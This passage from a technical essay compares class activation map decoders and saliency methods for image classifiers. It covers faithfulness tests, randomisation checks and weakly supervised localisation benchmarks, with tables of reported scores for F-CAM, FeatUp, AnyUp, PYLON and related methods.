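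For a feature upsampler, the equivalent control computes the averaging weights from position and colour alone, as Wimmer and colleagues did with AnyUp. For F-CAM, the builder could train a separate network on the same sampled pixels but give it the photograph instead of the classifier's features. If that network localised as well as F-CAM, the frozen features would matter only through the CAMs that supply the pixel labels.

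### Measuring faithfulness

A fair comparison keeps the same number of pixels for every map. Deletion and insertion both do this at every step. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good map makes the class score rise quickly. The comparison should include the enlarged CAM and the map made from the raw photograph.

A reconstruction decoder's raw output ranks pixels by brightness, so there is no reason to expect it to score well. Deletion would remove a white cat on a dark rug first, but this would be an accident, since with a black cat it would remove brighter parts of the image first. The refined CAM should score roughly the same as the coarse CAM when the evidence lies on the object, and worse when the classifier also uses background that the outline removes. FeatUp and JAFAR showed small gains over interpolation.

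The *Investigating and Simplifying* paper also used remove-and-retrain, a test that deletes the highest-ranked pixels from the training images and trains new classifiers on what remains. A large fall in accuracy shows that the deleted pixels contained information about the class. Retraining avoids testing a classifier on masked images unlike those it was trained on, but it no longer tests the original classifier. A map that covered the whole object would do very well even if the original classifier had used only a small part of it.

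Faithfulness and randomisation tests can also disagree. Binder and colleagues replaced patches of images with blurred copies and found that guided backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients and integrated gradients, which sum gradients over scaled versions of the input. They take this as evidence against ranking methods by randomisation. Another explanation is that the features that support a class often lie on an object's edges, so a map of edges can score well on this kind of occlusion test without depending on the class. A map that stays the same when the class changes is therefore still flawed, even if its occlusion score is good.

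### When the classifier used only the head

Choe and colleagues note that classifiers focus on the most discriminative parts of objects, while localisation rewards covering the whole object. Suppose a bird fills 7,500 pixels of a 224×224 photograph and its head fills 1,500 of them. The classifier identifies the species from the head alone. Map A marks the head, and map B marks the whole bird evenly.

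| Measure | Map A (head) | Map B (whole bird) |
|---|---|---|
| IoU of a 45×40 head box or the full 120×100 bird box with the true box | 0.15, a miss | 1.00, a hit |
| PxAP for this photograph | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Drop in confidence when only the marked part is visible | 0% | 0% |
| Head pixels gone after deleting 1,500 pixels | 1,500 | about 300 |

Map B scores higher on localisation, although four fifths of the pixels it marks had no effect on the answer. Average drop doesn't reveal this, because both maps keep the head. The deletion test reveals it because map B ranks all the bird's pixels equally, so deletion at first removes only about a fifth of the head.

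A direct check is to hide the head and the body in turn. If confidence drops sharply without the head but stays the same without the body, map B is wrong about what the classifier uses. If confidence stays high in both cases, the classifier may be able to use either part. The coarse CAM alone is not enough to decide this, because each cell's value also depends on pixels outside the cell, so a peak on the head may include evidence from the neck and wings.

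This is a real concern for F-CAM, whose training spreads the foreground across everything that looks like the object. Its large localisation gains on bird photographs might come partly from covering areas the classifier didn't use. Choe and colleagues suspect that classifiers for the CUB bird dataset use only parts of the birds. Every picture contains a bird, so a general bird shape doesn't help to tell the species apart.

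### Reference points for localisation scores

A localisation score is hard to interpret without knowing what a trivial method would get. Choe and colleagues provide two reference points. One is a centred Gaussian, the same smooth bump in the middle of every image. Its width doesn't matter, because varying the threshold gives discs of every size. The other is a few-shot baseline, a network trained directly on a small number of images with human-drawn boxes or masks.

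They divide each dataset into three parts: a large training set with class labels only, a small validation set with boxes or masks, and a test set. For each method, they try 30 random settings and keep the one that scores best on the validation set. This gives every method the same amount of help from human annotation. The table shows their 2020 averages over VGG, InceptionV3 and ResNet50.

| Method | ImageNet, MaxBoxAcc | CUB, MaxBoxAcc | OpenImages, PxAP |
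|---|---|---|---|
| Centred Gaussian | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Few-shot baseline | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

The Gaussian does well on CUB because most birds are near the centre of the image. A 150×150 box counts as a hit for any bird whose own box lies inside it and fills at least half of it. CAM's score of 68.8 on CUB is only 28% of the way from the Gaussian's score to the few-shot baseline's, compared with 58% on OpenImages and 80% on ImageNet. About two thirds of the random settings tried for ResNet50 on CUB did worse than the Gaussian.

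Five methods proposed as improvements on the CAM gained almost nothing under these conditions. The best averaged 64.0 across the three datasets, against 63.8 for the plain CAM. F-CAM, a later method, does much better. Averaged over the same three kinds of classifier, it scores 86.5 on CUB, below the few-shot baseline, and 70.6 on OpenImages, slightly above the baseline.

The few-shot baseline used five labelled images per class on CUB and OpenImages and ten on ImageNet. In the 2020 experiments, it had no separate images for choosing its settings, so Choe and colleagues later repeated the test, setting aside a fifth of the labelled images for this. Under revised metrics, the baseline averaged 85.0 on CUB and 66.4 on OpenImages, compared with 70.8 and 60.5 for the CAM. Someone who needs only outlines and can draw a few masks may therefore be better off training a network directly on those masks.

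Both reference methods get a substantial score despite having no connection to the classifier. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of maps that fail randomisation tests. On OpenImages, with the revised metric, guided backpropagation averaged 54.2 and plain gradients 54.8, while the Gaussian scored 46.7. Localisation scores can't show whether a map depends on the class or follows edges.

### Choosing models with human boxes

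Boxes and masks on the validation images are a form of supervision, even if no network trains on them. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, 2024) argues that using them to choose a model makes "weakly supervised" scores unrealistic, because someone with only class labels couldn't have made the same choice. The ImageNet validation set has ten annotated images for each of 1,000 classes, or 10,000 images. MaxBoxAcc also picks the best threshold on the test set, which gives the method still more information.

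They replaced the human boxes with automatic ones from three programs. Selective Search groups similar pixels without any training. A region proposal network (RPN) learns from human boxes in other datasets to find objects. For these two, the researchers kept the boxes containing the CAM's highest point and chose the one where the classifier was most confident. The third program, CLIP, learned from images with text and produced a CAM for the known class, which they turned into a box. The scores below are MaxBoxAcc for the plain CAM on ResNet50. In every row but the last, they used the boxes to choose both the model and the threshold.

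| Basis for choosing the model | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Human boxes | 69.2 | 63.9 |
| RPN boxes | 68.9 | 62.9 |
| CLIP boxes | 68.0 | 63.9 |
| Selective Search boxes | 22.8 | 45.9 |
| Class labels only | 29.4 | 46.8 |

With class labels only, the CAM scored well below Choe and colleagues' centred Gaussian on both datasets. The main cause is that localisation peaks before classification accuracy does, which also affected F-CAM's classifiers. Thresholds may also explain some of the difference. In their realistic setting without boxes, Murtaza and colleagues used Otsu's method, which they say underestimates performance.

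For a fully trained classifier, the highest point of the CAM lay inside the bird's bounding box in 98.0% of CUB test images. The boxes are large and usually central, which makes a high score easier to reach, but the result suggests that the CAMs mark too small or too large an area rather than the wrong place.

The automatic boxes are a practical way to tune a decoder, although RPN still relies on human boxes indirectly. CLIP avoids this and did about as well. The Selective Search boxes were poor, but good enough for choosing reasonable models on CUB, which scored 61.2 with the best test threshold. The thresholds chosen with those boxes were very poor.

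The same objection applies to decoders. Belharbi and colleagues used annotated images to choose F-CAM's settings, and tuning an expansion network's post-processing on human-drawn masks would also weaken the claim that it works without labels.

### Cheaper maps to beat

A decoder should beat methods that need no training. The obvious comparison is the enlarged CAM, which on ResNet50 takes about a sixtieth of the time of an F-CAM map. A better comparison for a reconstruction decoder is the plain average of the last feature maps, used by the label-free saliency method LaFAM. In the cat-and-dog picture, the averages are 1.5, 1, 0 and 1. This map marks both animals and is the same for every class. If a decoder trained without labels can't locate objects better than this average, its training has added only edge detail.

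Englebert and colleagues report that Poly-CAM, which needs no decoder, performs competitively with earlier methods on the insertion and deletion metrics. *CAMERAS* also needs no training, and combines feature maps and gradients computed at several image sizes. It warns that earlier layers have higher resolution but are insensitive to the class, so using them for detail can make a map fail the randomisation tests. Decoders with skip connections have the same problem because they also use earlier layers.

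Computation grows with the number of pixels, so running an image at 224, 448 and 672 pixels per side takes about 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 times as much computation as running it only at 224. That is acceptable for checking a few images, but for millions of them a trained decoder could take less computation overall.

Unlike the other alternatives, the Pyramid Localization Network (PYLON) is itself a classifier, designed to produce finer CAMs. In *Improved image classification explainability with high-accuracy heatmaps*, Preechakul, Sriswasdi and colleagues report better resolution and accuracy than ordinary CAMs. PYLON suits someone still choosing a classifier, for example for medical images, but it can't explain an existing frozen one.

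### How the decoders compare

In the table below, "derived" means the result follows from how the method works, "expected" means it is likely but needs an experiment, and "measured" means researchers have published it. The upsampler in the table only averages coarse features, as JAFAR and AnyUp do.

| Test | Reconstruction decoder alone | CAM from a feature upsampler | F-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about a second class | No change (derived) | Changes with the coarse CAM (derived) | No change (derived) |
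| Randomise the output weights, keep the decoder | No change (derived) | Changes with the coarse CAM (derived) | No change (derived) |
| Randomise the output weights, retrain the decoder | No change beyond training noise (derived) | Changes with the coarse CAM (derived) | Changes (expected) |
| Randomise deeper layers, retrain the decoder | Draws the photograph again (expected) | Changes, with similar edges (expected) | Changes, with similar edges (expected) |
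| Use the photograph instead | Nearly the same edges if the reconstruction is accurate (derived) | Keeps most of the gain (measured for AnyUp, in segmentation only) | Keeps part of the gain (expected) |
| Faithfulness | Unrelated to the class (derived) | Small gains over interpolation (measured for JAFAR) | Keeps the evidence on the object but adds unused parts (expected) |
| Localisation | Follows edges, not the chosen object (expected) | Better outlines but the same errors of place (expected) | Large gains over the CAM (measured) |

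We can't tell from published scores how much F-CAM gains from the class information in its training, because neither Tagaris and colleagues nor Belharbi and colleagues measured the expansion network's localisation. A fair comparison would attach the same decoder, with the same skip connections, to one frozen classifier and change only the training target, which would be the image, the classifier's features or pixels sampled from its CAMs. All three versions would use the same post-processing and be tuned over the same number of settings. Scoring the raw photograph as a fourth map would show whether any of the three decoders was worth training.

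| Method | Training signal | Class-specific | Cost for each new classifier | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged CAM | None | Yes | None | The coarse values account for the class score, and localisation beats a centred Gaussian when human boxes guide the choice of model |
| Average of feature maps (LaFAM) | None | No | None | Depends on the features alone, by construction |
| Poly-CAM | None | Yes | None | Competitive insertion and deletion scores |
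| *CAMERAS* | None | Yes | None, but several passes per image | Its researchers report precise maps that still pass randomisation tests |
| PYLON | Class labels | Yes | Training a new classifier | Its researchers report better resolution and accuracy than CAMs |
| Expansion network | The input image | Only through the coarse CAM | One training run | An illustration on one photograph |
| FeatUp and JAFAR | The classifier's features | Yes, with its class weights | One training run | Small faithfulness gains on vision transformers |
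| AnyUp | The features of one network | Yes, with the classifier's class weights | Usually none | Segmentation scores, including on networks it hadn't trained on |
| F-CAM | Pixels sampled from CAMs | No | One training run with class labels | Large localisation gains on two datasets |
| Mask decoder of Dabkowski and Gal | The classifier's scores on masked images | Yes, if training includes wrong classes | One training run with class labels | Localisation close to that of a network trained on boxes |
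| Explainer of Stalder and colleagues | The classifier's scores on masked images | Yes | One training run with class labels | Agreement with human segmentations on two datasets |
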